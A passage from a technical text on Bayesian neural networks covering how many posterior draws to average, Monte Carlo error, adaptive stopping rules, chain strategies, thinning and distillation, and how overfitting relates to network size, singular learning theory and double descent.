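
Like the momentum in HMC, these numbers have no meaning for the network. Instead of drawing the weights directly, we first draw the list ξ from its own distribution and then draw the weights given ξ. The weights then follow the original posterior exactly, because

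p(w | D) = ∫ p(w | ξ, D) p(ξ | D) dξ.

In the log posterior, example i and unit k contribute an amount of curvature that can point upwards and is proportional to β rᵢ cₖ ψ″(wₖ·xᵢ). Here β is 1/σ² for the exact posterior, rᵢ is the error on the example and cₖ is the unit's output weight. Once we know ξ, this becomes

β rᵢ cₖ ψ″(wₖ·xᵢ) − λ.

A large enough λ makes every such term negative, so the distribution of the weights given ξ is log-concave.

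The distribution of ξ must be log-concave too, which requires the weights to vary little once ξ is known. McDonald and Barron ensure this with a restrictive prior and a very large number of inputs. The full conditions are:

- The output weights are fixed at V/h or −V/h, where h is the number of hidden units, and only the d input weights are random.
- All inputs lie between −1 and 1.
- The prior is uniform over input weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 for each hidden unit.
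- The number of weights d is at least A(βn)², where n is the number of training examples and A depends on V, ψ and the range of the targets.
- h log(2d/δ) is at most βn, for some δ no larger than 0.05.

With tanh units, V = 1, targets between −1 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the formula for A gives about 480. For 1,000 training examples, these conditions require at least 480 million input weights but allow no more than 42 hidden units. Each example would have to consist of more than 11 million numbers, whereas a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. With a more realistic noise standard deviation of 0.1, the minimum rises to 4.8 trillion weights. A higher temperature lowers β, which reduces both the required number of weights and the permitted number of hidden units.

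McDonald and Barron consider their bound loose and conjecture that d only has to grow in proportion to βn, rather than to its square. Even if they are right, the theorem would not cover networks with several hidden layers, trainable output weights or the usual Gaussian prior.

A related paper, *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors* (McDonald and Barron, 2024), allows a Gaussian prior if its variance is small enough. Its method builds the network one hidden unit at a time, drawing each new unit's weights from a distribution that favours outputs similar to the remaining errors. The prior standard deviation can be at most about 0.18 with 1,000 examples, errors of up to 1, a constant input for the bias and a typical choice of the method's scale factor. Such a prior is much closer to the ones people use, but the method does not sample networks from the joint posterior of all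 the units.

Both papers leave open how best to run the sampler, and fast sampling does not guarantee good predictions. McDonald and Barron prove separately that the posterior average predicts well, but only for weights restricted to a grid. The grid must be coarse for this guarantee and very fine for the guarantee of fast sampling, and they have not found a setting in which both hold.

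## How many sampled networks to average

An average over S sampled networks estimates the posterior average, so a second run of the sampler would give a slightly different answer. The random error in this estimate, called Monte Carlo error, shrinks as S grows, but each extra network adds computation to every prediction.

### The error of a finite average

Take one input, and let f₁ to f_S be the outputs of S networks drawn independently from the posterior. Each output has the posterior average as its mean, and some variance v. The variances of independent numbers add, and dividing their sum by S divides its variance by S², so

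Var((1/S) Σₛ fₛ) = Sv/S² = v/S.

The standard error of the average, which is its typical error, is therefore √(v/S). In the one-weight example, the networks' outputs at x = 1 have a standard deviation of 0.37, so an average over 100 independent draws has a standard error of 0.037. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

Successive draws of a chain are correlated, so we replace S with the effective sample size. In the earlier example, where the correlation was 0.9, 1,000 draws had an effective sample size of 53. The standard error at x = 1 would then be 0.051, compared with 0.012 for 1,000 independent draws.

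We can also choose the number of networks from the precision we want. For the sample average to be within ε of the posterior average with 95 per cent probability, we need about 1.96² v/ε² independent draws. For ε = 0.01 at x = 1, that is about 5,300.

*bayesics* (2026), a paper on a software package for Bayesian statistics, warns that estimating the ends of an interval takes many more draws than estimating a mean. With S draws, the variance of an estimated quantile is about q(1 − q)/(Sg²), where q is the probability below the quantile and g is the density there. For a Gaussian quantity, the 2.5 per cent quantile therefore needs about seven times as many draws as the mean for the same precision.

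### What the error costs in prediction

Averaging over S draws instead of the exact posterior adds v/S to the expected squared error. At x = 3 in the one-weight example, the expected squared error is 0.209 for the exact posterior average and 0.286 for the MAP network. Since v is also 0.209 there, an average over S draws has an expected squared error of 0.209 × (1 + 1/S). This is 0.418 for one draw, 0.313 for two, 0.279 for three and 0.211 for 100, so three draws are enough to give a lower error than the MAP network.

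For log loss, let p be the probability that the posterior average gives to the observed class, and p̂ the estimate from S draws. If p̂ is close to p, then

−log p̂ ≈ −log p − (p̂ − p)/p + (p̂ − p)²/(2p²).

The middle term is zero on average, and the mean of (p̂ − p)² is v/S. The expected extra log loss is therefore about v/(2Sp²). Suppose that p = 0.7 and v = 0.09, so the individual networks' probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3:

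| Independent draws S | Standard error of the probability | Expected extra log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.0092 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.00092 |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 0.000092 |

The exact average has a log loss of 0.357 here, and averaging only ten draws raises it by less than 3 per cent. The variance v can't exceed p(1 − p), which it reaches when every network gives a probability of 0 or 1. The extra loss is therefore at most about (1 − p)/(2Sp), or 0.0021 for p = 0.7 and 100 draws.

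The approximation is unreliable when only a few networks give the observed class a high probability. Suppose 2 per cent of the posterior's networks give it a probability near 1 and the rest give it 0.0001. The exact average is about 0.02, for a log loss of 3.9. Ten draws have an 82 per cent chance of including none of that 2 per cent, in which case the log loss is 9.2. With 100 draws, the chance is still 13 per cent. Applications that depend on the probabilities of rare outcomes therefore need many more draws than the table suggests.

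### Why a larger S does not cause overfitting

Averaging more posterior draws does not risk overfitting, unlike training a network for longer. Mattei and Garreau give a short proof of this result, which they trace back to Marshall and Proschan in 1965.

Write f̄_S for the average over S networks and f̄₋ⱼ for the average that leaves out network j. There are S averages of this second kind, and each network is missing from exactly one of them, so their mean is the full average:

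f̄_S = (1/S) Σⱼ f̄₋ⱼ.

If the loss ℓ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

ℓ(f̄_S) ≤ (1/S) Σⱼ ℓ(f̄₋ⱼ).

Now suppose that the draws are exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws have this property. Every average that leaves out one network then has the same expected loss as any other average over S − 1 draws, and so

E ℓ(f̄_S) ≤ E ℓ(f̄_{S−1}).

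Squared error and log loss are convex, so adding another sampled network to the average never raises either in expectation. This holds for each test input, and therefore for the mean over a test set, even if the prior or the likelihood is wrong.

Averaging more networks does not cause overfitting, because the extra networks come from the same posterior as the first ones and fit the data no more closely. They only bring the prediction closer to the posterior average. That average may itself be overfitted if the model is poor, but changing the number of networks will not fix this.

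The gains also diminish quickly. With independent draws, adding the S-th network lowers the expected squared error by v/(S(S − 1)), which is v/2 for the second network and about v/10,000 for the hundredth. This reduction is an average, so an unlucky draw can still make the predictions on a particular test set slightly worse.

Successive draws from a chain are not exchangeable, because neighbours are more alike than distant draws. Mattei and Garreau show why this matters with an example of three networks. The first two are independent, and the third is a copy of the first. Averaging all three counts the first network twice, so the variance is (4 + 1)v/9 = 0.56v, compared with 0.5v for the average of the first two. A chain produces such copies whenever it rejects a proposal. Shuffling the stored draws makes them exchangeable, so the theorem applies again.

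### Accuracy can move either way

Classification error is not convex, so the theorem does not cover accuracy. Suppose there are two classes and the posterior average gives a photograph's true class a probability of 0.55. If the networks' probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over ten draws classifies the photograph correctly about 70 per cent of the time, and an average over 100 draws about 95 per cent of the time. If the true class gets only 0.45, these figures are 30 and 5 per cent, because the exact average is wrong and a small sample is sometimes right by luck.

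Mattei and Garreau prove a version of this for independent draws, under some technical conditions. As S grows, the expected error on an input eventually falls if the limiting average classifies it correctly, and eventually rises if the limiting average ranks the true class last. Accuracy on a whole test set depends on the mix of these two kinds of input.

They tested this in 2023 by classifying photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or a harmless growth. Their networks were versions of one trained network with randomly chosen units switched off, rather than posterior draws from MCMC. Over 500 repetitions, the log loss fell steadily as they averaged more versions. Accuracy rose on the images that the limiting average classified correctly and fell on the others, with no clear trend over the whole test set.

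### An error that no S removes

If the chain has not converged, its draws share an error, and averaging them leaves it in place. The expected squared distance from the posterior average is then

(shared error)² + v/S,

where v is the variance among the draws that the chain can produce. Consider again a chain in the one-weight example that never visits w = 0 or w = −1. Its average output at x = 3 is 0.996, and the correct value is 0.717. The outputs it does produce are nearly identical, so with 100 independent draws the standard error would be only 0.0002. The actual error is 0.28, more than a thousand times as large, and a million draws would not reduce it.

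A small standard error is therefore no substitute for convergence checks such as R-hat.

### How fast the gains level off in tests

The clearest figures for small S come from Mouallem Rosa and Arbel (2026), in *SoU-RHS*, a method that removes unneeded filters from image networks. They drew networks from a variational approximation, so the draws are independent but do not come from the exact posterior. They report the differences from an ordinary network, which we can convert into accuracies and log losses:

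| Draws S | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.3% | 0.450 | 60.1% | 1.433 |
| 5 | 86.3% | 0.412 | 61.8% | 1.372 |
| 10 | 86.7% | 0.399 | 62.3% | 1.350 |
| 100 | 87.0% | 0.388 | 62.7% | 1.330 |

The log loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.516 with one draw, 0.128 higher than with 100 draws. This excess fell to 0.062 with two draws, 0.024 with five and 0.011 with ten. It roughly halves whenever the number of draws, S, doubles, as the formula v/(2Sp²) predicts. Going from 10 draws to 100 added only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. These results are for draws around a single solution. Networks from a full posterior may disagree more and so need a larger S.

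Neal made a similar comparison with HMC draws in his 2022 talk. For the molecule data, he plotted the error on 751 held-out molecules for single draws and for averages over 5, 25, 250 and 1,000 successive draws. For CIFAR-10, he used single draws and averages over 50 and 250. He showed the results as curves, without figures for the gain at each step. Such plots are still a useful check for anyone with a long run. A run of 4,000 draws contains 160 separate averages over 25 draws, and their scatter shows how much Monte Carlo error remains at that size. The same run contains only four separate averages over 1,000 draws, so the estimate at that size is much rougher.

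Izmailov and colleagues note that the 40-network averages in their comparison of prior scales predicted worse than their main runs, which averaged 720 networks on CIFAR-10 and 1,200 on IMDB. The main runs also used more chains, so the difference may not come from the number of networks alone.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

All these experiments used the same number of draws, S, for every input, although some inputs need far fewer than others. If nearly all the networks classify a photograph as a cat, a handful of draws will be enough to determine the predicted class. If the two most probable classes are nearly tied, it may take thousands, because the number of draws needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between their probabilities.

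In October 2026, Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, proposed a rule that chooses S separately for each input. To select a class, it works as follows:

1. Draw a network and compute its class probabilities for the input.
2. Update a lower and an upper bound on each class's average probability.
3. Tighten the bounds. Keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound found so far, and use the fact that the probabilities add up to one. If two of three classes have lower bounds of 0.6 and 0.1, for example, the third can have at most 0.3.
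4. Stop if the leading class's lower bound is above the upper bound of every other class.
5. If this has not happened after a maximum number of draws, return the leading class but mark it as unresolved.

The rule uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with a probability of at least 95 per cent. It stops when the leading class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound, so if the intervals are correct, it has chosen the class with the highest average probability. Ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals would not give the same guarantee. Each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong at a single check, and checking after every draw and stopping at the first clear result creates many chances for an error.

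The intervals come from imaginary bets, a construction by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. To test whether a class could have an average probability of m, a gambler starts with one unit of money. After each draw yᵢ, the gambler's money changes by a factor of

1 + λᵢ(yᵢ − m),

where the stake λᵢ may depend only on earlier draws. If m is the true average, every bet is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. We can therefore rule out any m for which it does. Suppose that every draw gives the class 0.9 and the gambler tests m = 0.5 with a stake of 1. The money then grows by a factor of 1.4 per draw and passes 20 at the ninth draw. The interval contains all the values of m that have survived. The full method bets in both directions and combines the bets on all classes.

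Denoodt and Hess also give stopping rules for two other purposes. If we need all the class probabilities, we stop when every bound is within some ε of the current estimate. If we only need to know whether any class's probability reaches a threshold, such as 90 per cent, we stop when a lower bound reaches it or all the upper bounds are below it.

They tested class selection on 1,000 CIFAR-100 photographs, with a maximum of 200 draws. As a reference, they used the class chosen by a separate average over 1,000 draws:

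| Draws per photograph | Agreement with the reference | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98.4% | 0.125 s |
| 136 | 99.8% | 0.566 s |
| 200 | 99.8% | 0.813 s |
| Adaptive, 48.6 on average | 99.8% | 0.253 s |

At least 136 draws per photograph were needed for a fixed number to match the adaptive rule's agreement with the reference. With the adaptive rule, half of the photographs needed 24 draws or fewer. The rule reached a decision on 89.9 per cent of the photographs, and all those decisions agreed with the reference. The undecided tenth used the full 200 draws each, about 42 per cent of all the draws. Computing the bounds took 0.055 of the 0.253 seconds, although the program checked the rule at only eight points. A fixed 30 draws took half as long as the adaptive rule, so the rule is worth using only if the last 1.4 percentage points of agreement matter.

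The guarantee covers agreement with the reference average, not with the correct labels. Denoodt and Hess drew their networks independently from a Laplace approximation, which is a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, so the guarantee applies to the average over that Gaussian, which may differ from the posterior average.

With MCMC, we cannot feed the chain's draws into the rule in order. The bets are fair only if each draw has the right mean whatever came before, but a chain's next draw tends to resemble its last one. We can instead pick networks at random, with replacement, from the stored draws. These picks are independent, so the guarantee holds, but only for the average over the stored networks. We could then be 95 per cent confident that the 50 or so networks we have run give the same class as all 10,000 stored networks would, but this would not show that the stored networks represent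 the posterior.

### Many chains or long chains

A fixed number of networks can come from one long chain or from many short ones. To compare them, suppose that the chains settle in different regions and that their long-run averages for some input have a variance of b. Within each chain, the networks' predictions have a variance of u. With K chains and m effective draws from each, the variance of the overall average is

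b/K + u/(Km).

More draws per chain reduce only the second term. For b = 0.04, u = 0.05 and 1,000 effective draws in total, we get:

| Chains K | Effective draws per chain m | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.009 |

If b were zero, all four rows would have the same error, 0.007, and one long chain would be best because it needs only one burn-in. The long HMC chains of Izmailov and colleagues came close to this case, since two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one for the same total computation.

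Short chains that start from trained networks behave differently. Sommer and colleagues compared the average performance of a single chain with that of all the chains together, using their MILE sampler on image and text classifiers:

| Data set | Weights | Accuracy, one chain | Accuracy, all chains | Log predictive density, one chain | Log predictive density, all chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
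| Ionosphere | 850 | 95.8% | 95.8% | −0.168 | −0.167 |
| MNIST | 7,452 | 93.9% | 97.0% | −0.209 | −0.129 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7,452 | 76.7% | 88.5% | −0.684 | −0.430 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 61,706 | 91.9% | 92.5% | −0.225 | −0.216 |
| IMDB | 55,778 | 75.4% | 78.2% | −0.583 | −0.481 |

Ionosphere is a small set of radar measurements, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing. Extra chains made no difference on Ionosphere but raised the accuracy of the small Fashion-MNIST classifier by almost 12 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from compensating for poor starting points, because the trained networks from which these chains began averaged only 74.2 per cent accuracy.

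The formula leaves out burn-in, which reduces the advantage of adding a chain over lengthening one. MILE spends 50,000 of its 60,000 steps per chain on burn-in and tuning, so the steps needed for a second chain could instead make the first one's sampling phase seven times as long. With the variances from the table and 100 effective draws per 10,000 steps, adding the second chain is still better, giving a variance of 0.0203 compared with 0.0401 for the longer chain. The second chain can also run at the same time on another processor, which is one reason why Sommer and Rügamer favour parallel chains over sequential exploration.

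Kobialka and colleagues ran 10,000 chains of 1,000 draws each on a small regression problem about aircraft wing noise. They added the chains to the average in five random orders. The log predictive density levelled off quickly but kept rising slowly up to the last chain. They consider 10 to 20 parallel chains practical on modern hardware.

The draws within each chain matter too. On the radar data, a single chain had a log predictive density of −0.154, while a deep ensemble of 8,000 trained networks had −0.292 with almost 1,000 times as much computation. Their accuracies, 94.4 and 91.5 per cent, differ by only two test cases, so the log predictive density is the better evidence here. On the wing-noise data, ten chains had a log predictive density of 0.766, compared with 0.029 for an ensemble of 125 networks that took about as long.

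However, even thousands of chains do not correct the weight of each region if they never leave the regions where they started.

### Thinning and storage

Thinning means keeping only every tenth or hundredth draw of a chain. It always discards some information, but if neighbouring draws are very similar, the loss is small. For the chain with a correlation of 0.9 between successive draws, thinning has this effect:

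| Draws kept | Networks stored | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 53 |
| Every 10th | 100 | 48 |
| Every 20th | 50 | 39 |
| Every 50th | 20 | 20 |

Thinning out 90 per cent of the networks here lowers the effective sample size by only 8 per cent. Keeping the first 100 draws instead would give an effective sample size of about 5. For this reason, Sommer and colleagues thin MILE's 10,000 sampling steps to 1,000 or 100 networks per chain, and found no notable loss in quality.

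Sommer and Rügamer advise against thinning during the run, except for extremely large networks. Disk space costs little, and a program can write draws to disk while the sampler continues. We can choose later which networks to use for each purpose, since estimating a tail probability takes more draws than estimating a mean. A full record also helps to diagnose a chain that has gone wrong.

Whether it is practical to store many sampled networks depends on how many weights each one has. At four bytes per weight, 10,000 copies of a network take up 28 megabytes if it has 700 weights and 2.9 terabytes if it has 73 million. Even small networks can need a lot of storage when thousands of chains are run. Kobialka and colleagues needed about 100 gigabytes for the compressed draws from a single experiment.

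### The cost of prediction

Disk space is cheap, but running thousands of stored networks on every new input takes a lot of computation. The networks should also all fit into working memory, since loading them from disk for each batch of inputs slows prediction further. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) describes this memory requirement as impractical for small embedded devices, for deep ensembles as well as for MCMC. It replaces the repeated evaluations with a single pass that handles probability distributions.

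The simplest way to reduce the computation needed for prediction is to average over only some of the stored networks. With the variances from the chain example, an average over ten chains with 1,000 effective draws each has a standard error of 0.063. Using ten draws from each chain raises it only to 0.067, with a hundredth of the computation. The other 9,900 networks reduce the error very little here because almost all of it comes from having only ten chains.

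We can also make each network smaller. On CIFAR-10, Mouallem Rosa and Arbel removed enough filters that running ten draws took 21 per cent of the arithmetic of one unpruned network. The figure was 62 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 111 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes. On all three, the ten draws had a much lower log loss than the unpruned network. Their accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and about 1 point higher on Tiny ImageNet.

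### Distilling many networks into a few

Distillation compresses a large set of sampled networks into a smaller set that predicts nearly as well. Sommer and Rügamer consider it one of the main unsolved problems for sampling and call for public collections of posterior draws on which researchers could compare methods.

One approach is to select a few of the stored networks and weight them unequally, so that their average stays close to the average over all the stored networks. This can work better than thinning, which ignores the networks' predictions. If two networks make nearly the same predictions, one can represent both, and a network from a region with few draws can still be kept.

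Another approach is to train a single new network to reproduce the average. If p̄(y | xᵢ) is the average's prediction for input xᵢ, we minimise

−Σᵢ Σ_y p̄(y | xᵢ) log q(y | xᵢ),

where q is the new network's prediction. Prediction then takes one evaluation instead of thousands. However, the new network has only the average to learn from, so its output no longer separates noise in the data from disagreement among the sampled networks. It may also depart from the average on inputs unlike those used for distillation, which is where the disagreement would have been most informative.

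Distillation also loses the protection against overfitting, because the proof requires exchangeable draws with equal weights. If we choose or weight networks by how well they predict some data set, we are fitting that data set and need separate data to test the choice.

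## How training-set size and network size affect overfitting

Averaging more sampled networks does not cause overfitting, but each network can have too many weights for the number of training examples. Neal recalls that the usual remedies around 1990 were using a small network, applying weight decay or stopping the training early. He has argued since his thesis that a Bayesian network does not need to be small to avoid overfitting.

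We can measure overfitting by the gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data.

### How a single fitted model overfits

Suppose the linear model f(x) = wx, which has one weight, is trained on n examples that all have x = 1, and the noise variance is 1. Each target is then the true weight plus noise. Without a penalty, the best-fitting weight is the mean of the targets.

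The true weight has an expected squared error of 1 on any target. The fitted weight has only 1 − 1/n on the training targets, because it has moved towards their noise. On new targets it has 1 + 1/n, because its own error has a variance of 1/n. With d weights instead of one, an unpenalised fit has

training error = 1 − d/n and test error = 1 + d/n,

if d is at most n and the new targets come from the same inputs. With 50 weights and 100 examples, the errors are 0.5 and 1.5. With 100 weights, the training error is zero and the test error is 2.

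### How the posterior narrows with more examples

Now give the single weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior variance is 1/(1 + n), and the posterior average predicts a new target with variance 1 + 1/(1 + n). The MAP model predicts the same mean but always with a variance of 1. The last three columns show how far each forecast's expected test log loss exceeds that of the true weight:

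| n | Posterior variance | Predictive variance | Unpenalised fit | MAP | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.203 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 1.09 | 0.0500 | 0.0455 | 0.0435 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 1.01 | 0.00500 | 0.00495 | 0.00493 |

The average differs most from the fitted models when there is little data. Its advantage over the MAP model is 0.047 at n = 1 and 0.00002 at n = 100.

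The gap between test and training log loss is 1/n for the unpenalised fit, 1/(n + 1) for the MAP model and 1/(n + 2) for the average. Even the exact average has a gap, although its prior and likelihood are correct and no other forecast has a lower expected loss. A gap is therefore a fault only when a smaller or more strongly regularised model would have had a lower test loss.

More examples narrow the posterior only for weights that affect the model's outputs on those examples. If we add a second weight for an input that is zero in every training example, the posterior for this weight is the same as its prior, however large n is. If the second input is 1 in a new example, the predictive variance at n = 100 is 2.01, while the MAP model's is still 1. A large network can have many combinations of weights that the training data don't constrain, so even a large data set may leave the predictions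 uncertain.

Fisher and Marzouk increased the number of training examples, the width of the network and the number of inputs in proportion. The predictions did not become more certain, and their variance rose for a given ratio of width to examples. They used a prior restricted to weight settings that fit the training data equally well, so the result may not hold for an ordinary Gaussian prior.

### Neal's argument for large networks

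If the prior and likelihood are correct, the posterior average has the lowest expected loss of any forecast, including that of any smaller network. Switching to a smaller network therefore cannot lower the expected loss, however few training examples there are. More data can't raise the expected loss either, since a forecaster could ignore the extra examples. Neal concludes that a correctly specified Bayesian model has no trade-off between bias and variance.

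*Computing with infinite networks* likewise says that an infinitely wide network trained by maximum likelihood will overfit, but that choosing a network's size based on the amount of data "makes little sense to a Bayesian".

The argument implies only that a smaller network would not do better. With one training example, the average in the table still has an excess loss of 0.203. The argument also depends on several premises, some more certain than others.

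One argument for the large network is that it describes the problem better than the small one. Neal points out that the function we need is seldom a sum of three tanh functions, but a network with enough hidden units can approximate any function. This is a good reason to distrust small networks, although it does not show that a particular large one is right.

The prior must also remain sensible as the network grows, which Neal's 1/√N scaling of the output weights ensures. Without this scaling, a larger network's prior gives more probability to extreme functions, and the argument against overfitting no longer holds.

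Even with the right scaling, a finite network need not behave like an infinitely wide one after training. The infinite-width limit assumes far more units per layer than training examples, which real networks rarely have. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) developed an approximate theory for networks whose width is comparable to the number of training examples. They tested it on handwritten digits by sampling networks with 200 units per layer from the posterior, using NUTS and a Langevin sampler. Across different numbers of layers and examples, the theory accounted for 99.3 per cent of the variation in training loss and 99.9 per cent of the variation in test error. The networks were heavily overparameterised, with 40,000 weights between two such layers and at most a few thousand training examples, but their test error was still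 predictable and depended on their width and depth.

The last two premises are that the prior and likelihood are right and that the chains sample the posterior. Neither holds exactly for a real network. Good results with large networks, such as those in Neal's thesis, show that the errors can be small enough that the conclusion still holds. Neal's 2022 networks had between five and six weights per training example.

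### Watanabe's error law

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out how fast the loss falls as the number of training examples n grows, for a model that can represent the true distribution exactly. The rate depends on the real log canonical threshold λ, which replaces the number of weights.

Let K(w) be the amount by which the expected log loss of weights w exceeds that of the best weights. For small ε, the prior probability of the nearly best weights shrinks as

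P(K(w) ≤ ε) ∝ ε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. If there is a single best setting and K rises quadratically in every direction around it, the region where K ≤ ε has a radius proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Statisticians call such a model regular.

Neural networks are usually not regular. For example, if a network's output is v tanh(ux) and the true function is zero everywhere, every setting with u = 0 or v = 0 matches it exactly, and K is roughly proportional to u²v² when u and v are small. If u and v are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, 5.6 per cent of settings have u²v² below 0.0001. In a regular model, u² + v² would have to be that small, which is true of only 0.008 per cent of settings. λ is 1/2 for this network, rather than the regular value of d/2 = 1.

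λ can't exceed d/2 if the prior gives positive density to a best setting and K is smooth there. Under these conditions, K rises at most quadratically around that setting, so the nearly best region contains a ball with a radius proportional to √ε. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) notes that in deep learning the loss typically curves in far fewer directions than there are weights, so λ may be much smaller than d/2.

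We can see where the error law comes from by looking at the evidence p(D), the average of the likelihood over the prior. Weights with K well above 1/n have a likelihood lower by a factor of about exp(−nK), so they contribute little. The rest have a prior probability of about n^(−λ), which adds λ log n to −log p(D). The forecast for the next target is the ratio of the evidence with that target to the evidence without it. Its expected excess loss is therefore about

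λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ λ/n.

Watanabe (2009), in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, gives the full set of results for any temperature. At T = 1, the expected log losses exceed that of the true distribution by these amounts, apart from terms that shrink faster than 1/n:

| Forecast | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | (λ − 2ν)/n | λ/n |
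| One random posterior draw | (λ − ν)/n | (λ + ν)/n |

The second constant, ν, is the singular fluctuation. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) explains that λ sets the rate of learning, while ν measures the fluctuations that separate training loss from test loss. The gap between the two losses is 2ν/n in both rows. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, ν is also d/2, so a single draw has twice the excess test loss of the average. The results for the one-weight model at n = 100 are consistent with this, with an excess of 0.0099 for one draw and 0.0049 for the average.

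Although ν is hard to calculate in advance, we can estimate it from the sampled networks. For each training example, we compute the variance across the posterior of the log probability that the networks give to its target. The sum over all examples is the functional variance V, and for large n

expected test loss ≈ expected training loss + V/n.

In the one-weight model at n = 10, V/n averages 0.087 and the true gap is 0.083. The formula also applies to a regular model that does not contain the true distribution. For example, if the noise has twice the standard deviation that a linear model assumes, the gap is four times as large as it would otherwise be.

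The law describes a fixed network as n goes to infinity, and most networks are far from that limit. Neal's photograph classifier had 239,370 weights and 45,000 training examples, so d/(2n) is 2.66, which is higher than the 2.30 log loss of guessing uniformly among ten classes. Either λ is far below d/2 for this network or n is too small for the law to apply, and we can't determine which from the formula.

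The proof also assumes a smooth prior that is zero outside a bounded region, unlike a Gaussian, and an expected loss that is an analytic function of the weights. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the technical conditions are often hard to verify, and develops a version that holds at finite n. The law explains why the number of weights is a poor measure of complexity, but it does not predict a modern network's test loss.

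### Double descent

When models are fitted without a penalty, the test error can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again as the model grows, a pattern called double descent. The peak occurs where the model is just large enough to fit every training example. In a linear model, this happens when the number of parameters, d, is about equal to the number of training examples, n.

*Bayesian Double Descent* (Polson and Sokolov, 2025) illustrates double descent with polynomials of degree 1 to 50, fitted to 20 noisy observations of sin(5x). Degree 5 gave a good fit. Near degree 20, the curve passed through every point but swung wildly between them, and the test error peaked. Above degree 30, the test error fell again.

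Beyond the peak, infinitely many polynomials pass through all the points. Polson and Sokolov chose the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares, which tends to fluctuate less than the others.

To see why the peak arises, we can rotate the weights into combinations that affect the training outputs independently. Each combination has a singular value s, which measures how strongly it changes those outputs. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the fitted value of the combination has an error of σ/s. When d is close to n, some singular values are nearly zero, so the corresponding errors become very large.

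With a Gaussian prior of variance τ², the posterior mean multiplies each fitted value by

s²τ² / (σ² + s²τ²).

For σ = 0.3, τ = 1 and s = 0.1, the fitted value has an error of 3, and the prior multiplies that value by 0.1. At s = 5 the prior multiplies the fitted value by 0.996, so it barely changes a combination that the data determine well.

The same peak appears if we keep the model fixed and add data. Suppose that a linear model has 1,000 weights, each drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1/1,000, and that the inputs are independent Gaussians and the noise variance is 1. Standard formulas for random matrices give these expected squared errors on new inputs, over and above the noise:

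| Training examples n | Unpenalised fit with the smallest weights | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| 900 | 9.19 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 0.62 |
| 1,100 | 10.10 | 0.59 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. As the training set grows from 100 to 900 examples, the error of the unpenalised fit increases ninefold, while the error of the posterior average falls at every step.

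If we assume that the data contain no noise, the factor above is 1 for every s greater than zero, and the posterior mean becomes the unpenalised fit. The peak in this model therefore comes from a wrong likelihood. A badly scaled prior can also cause it. At n = 1,000, a prior standard deviation ten times too large raises the error of the average from 0.62 to about 4.6.

Polson and Sokolov also attribute the second descent to the prior. They argue that it does not conflict with the way Bayesian evidence favours simple models, because a large model can still predict well if the prior on its weights is suitable. This is convincing for linear models. But their plotted curve comes from the unpenalised fit, not a posterior average, and the improvement they describe at degree 50 is relative to the peak at degree 20. Degree 5 may still predict better, so this improvement does not establish their further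 claim that overparameterising gives a good model "for free".

### When a Bayesian network still overfits

The one-weight model with a single example shows what different faults do to the scores. The data always come from a weight with prior variance 1 and noise with variance 1, but the model may assume something else. All losses are expected log losses, and the last column adds V to the training loss to estimate the test loss:

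| Fault | Training loss | Test loss | Estimated test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.288 | 1.622 | 1.663 |
| Assumed noise standard deviation 0.5 | 0.609 | 2.386 | 1.185 |
| Prior standard deviation 10 | 1.263 | 1.761 | 1.753 |
| Prior standard deviation 0.1 | 1.895 | 1.904 | 1.914 |
| Chain stuck at the MAP weight | 1.169 | 1.669 | 1.169 |

Assuming too little noise does the most damage. The model fits the noise in the target and its predictions are too confident, so it has the lowest training loss and the highest test loss. Lowering the temperature of a correct likelihood has the same effect, but it can help if the likelihood assumed too much noise.

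A prior that is too wide also widens the gap between training and test loss, but less, because the average accounts for the extra uncertainty about the weight. A prior that is too narrow causes underfitting, where both losses are high and nearly equal, so someone who checked only the gap would miss the problem.

The stuck chain has no spread, so it predicts like a single fitted model. The harm depends on where the chain started. If it started at an unpenalised fit, the training loss would be 0.919 and the test loss 1.919. This could realistically happen to short chains that start at trained networks. Baglioni and colleagues also found that their posteriors became metastable in networks with more than five hidden layers, so a chain can remain in one region for a very long time.

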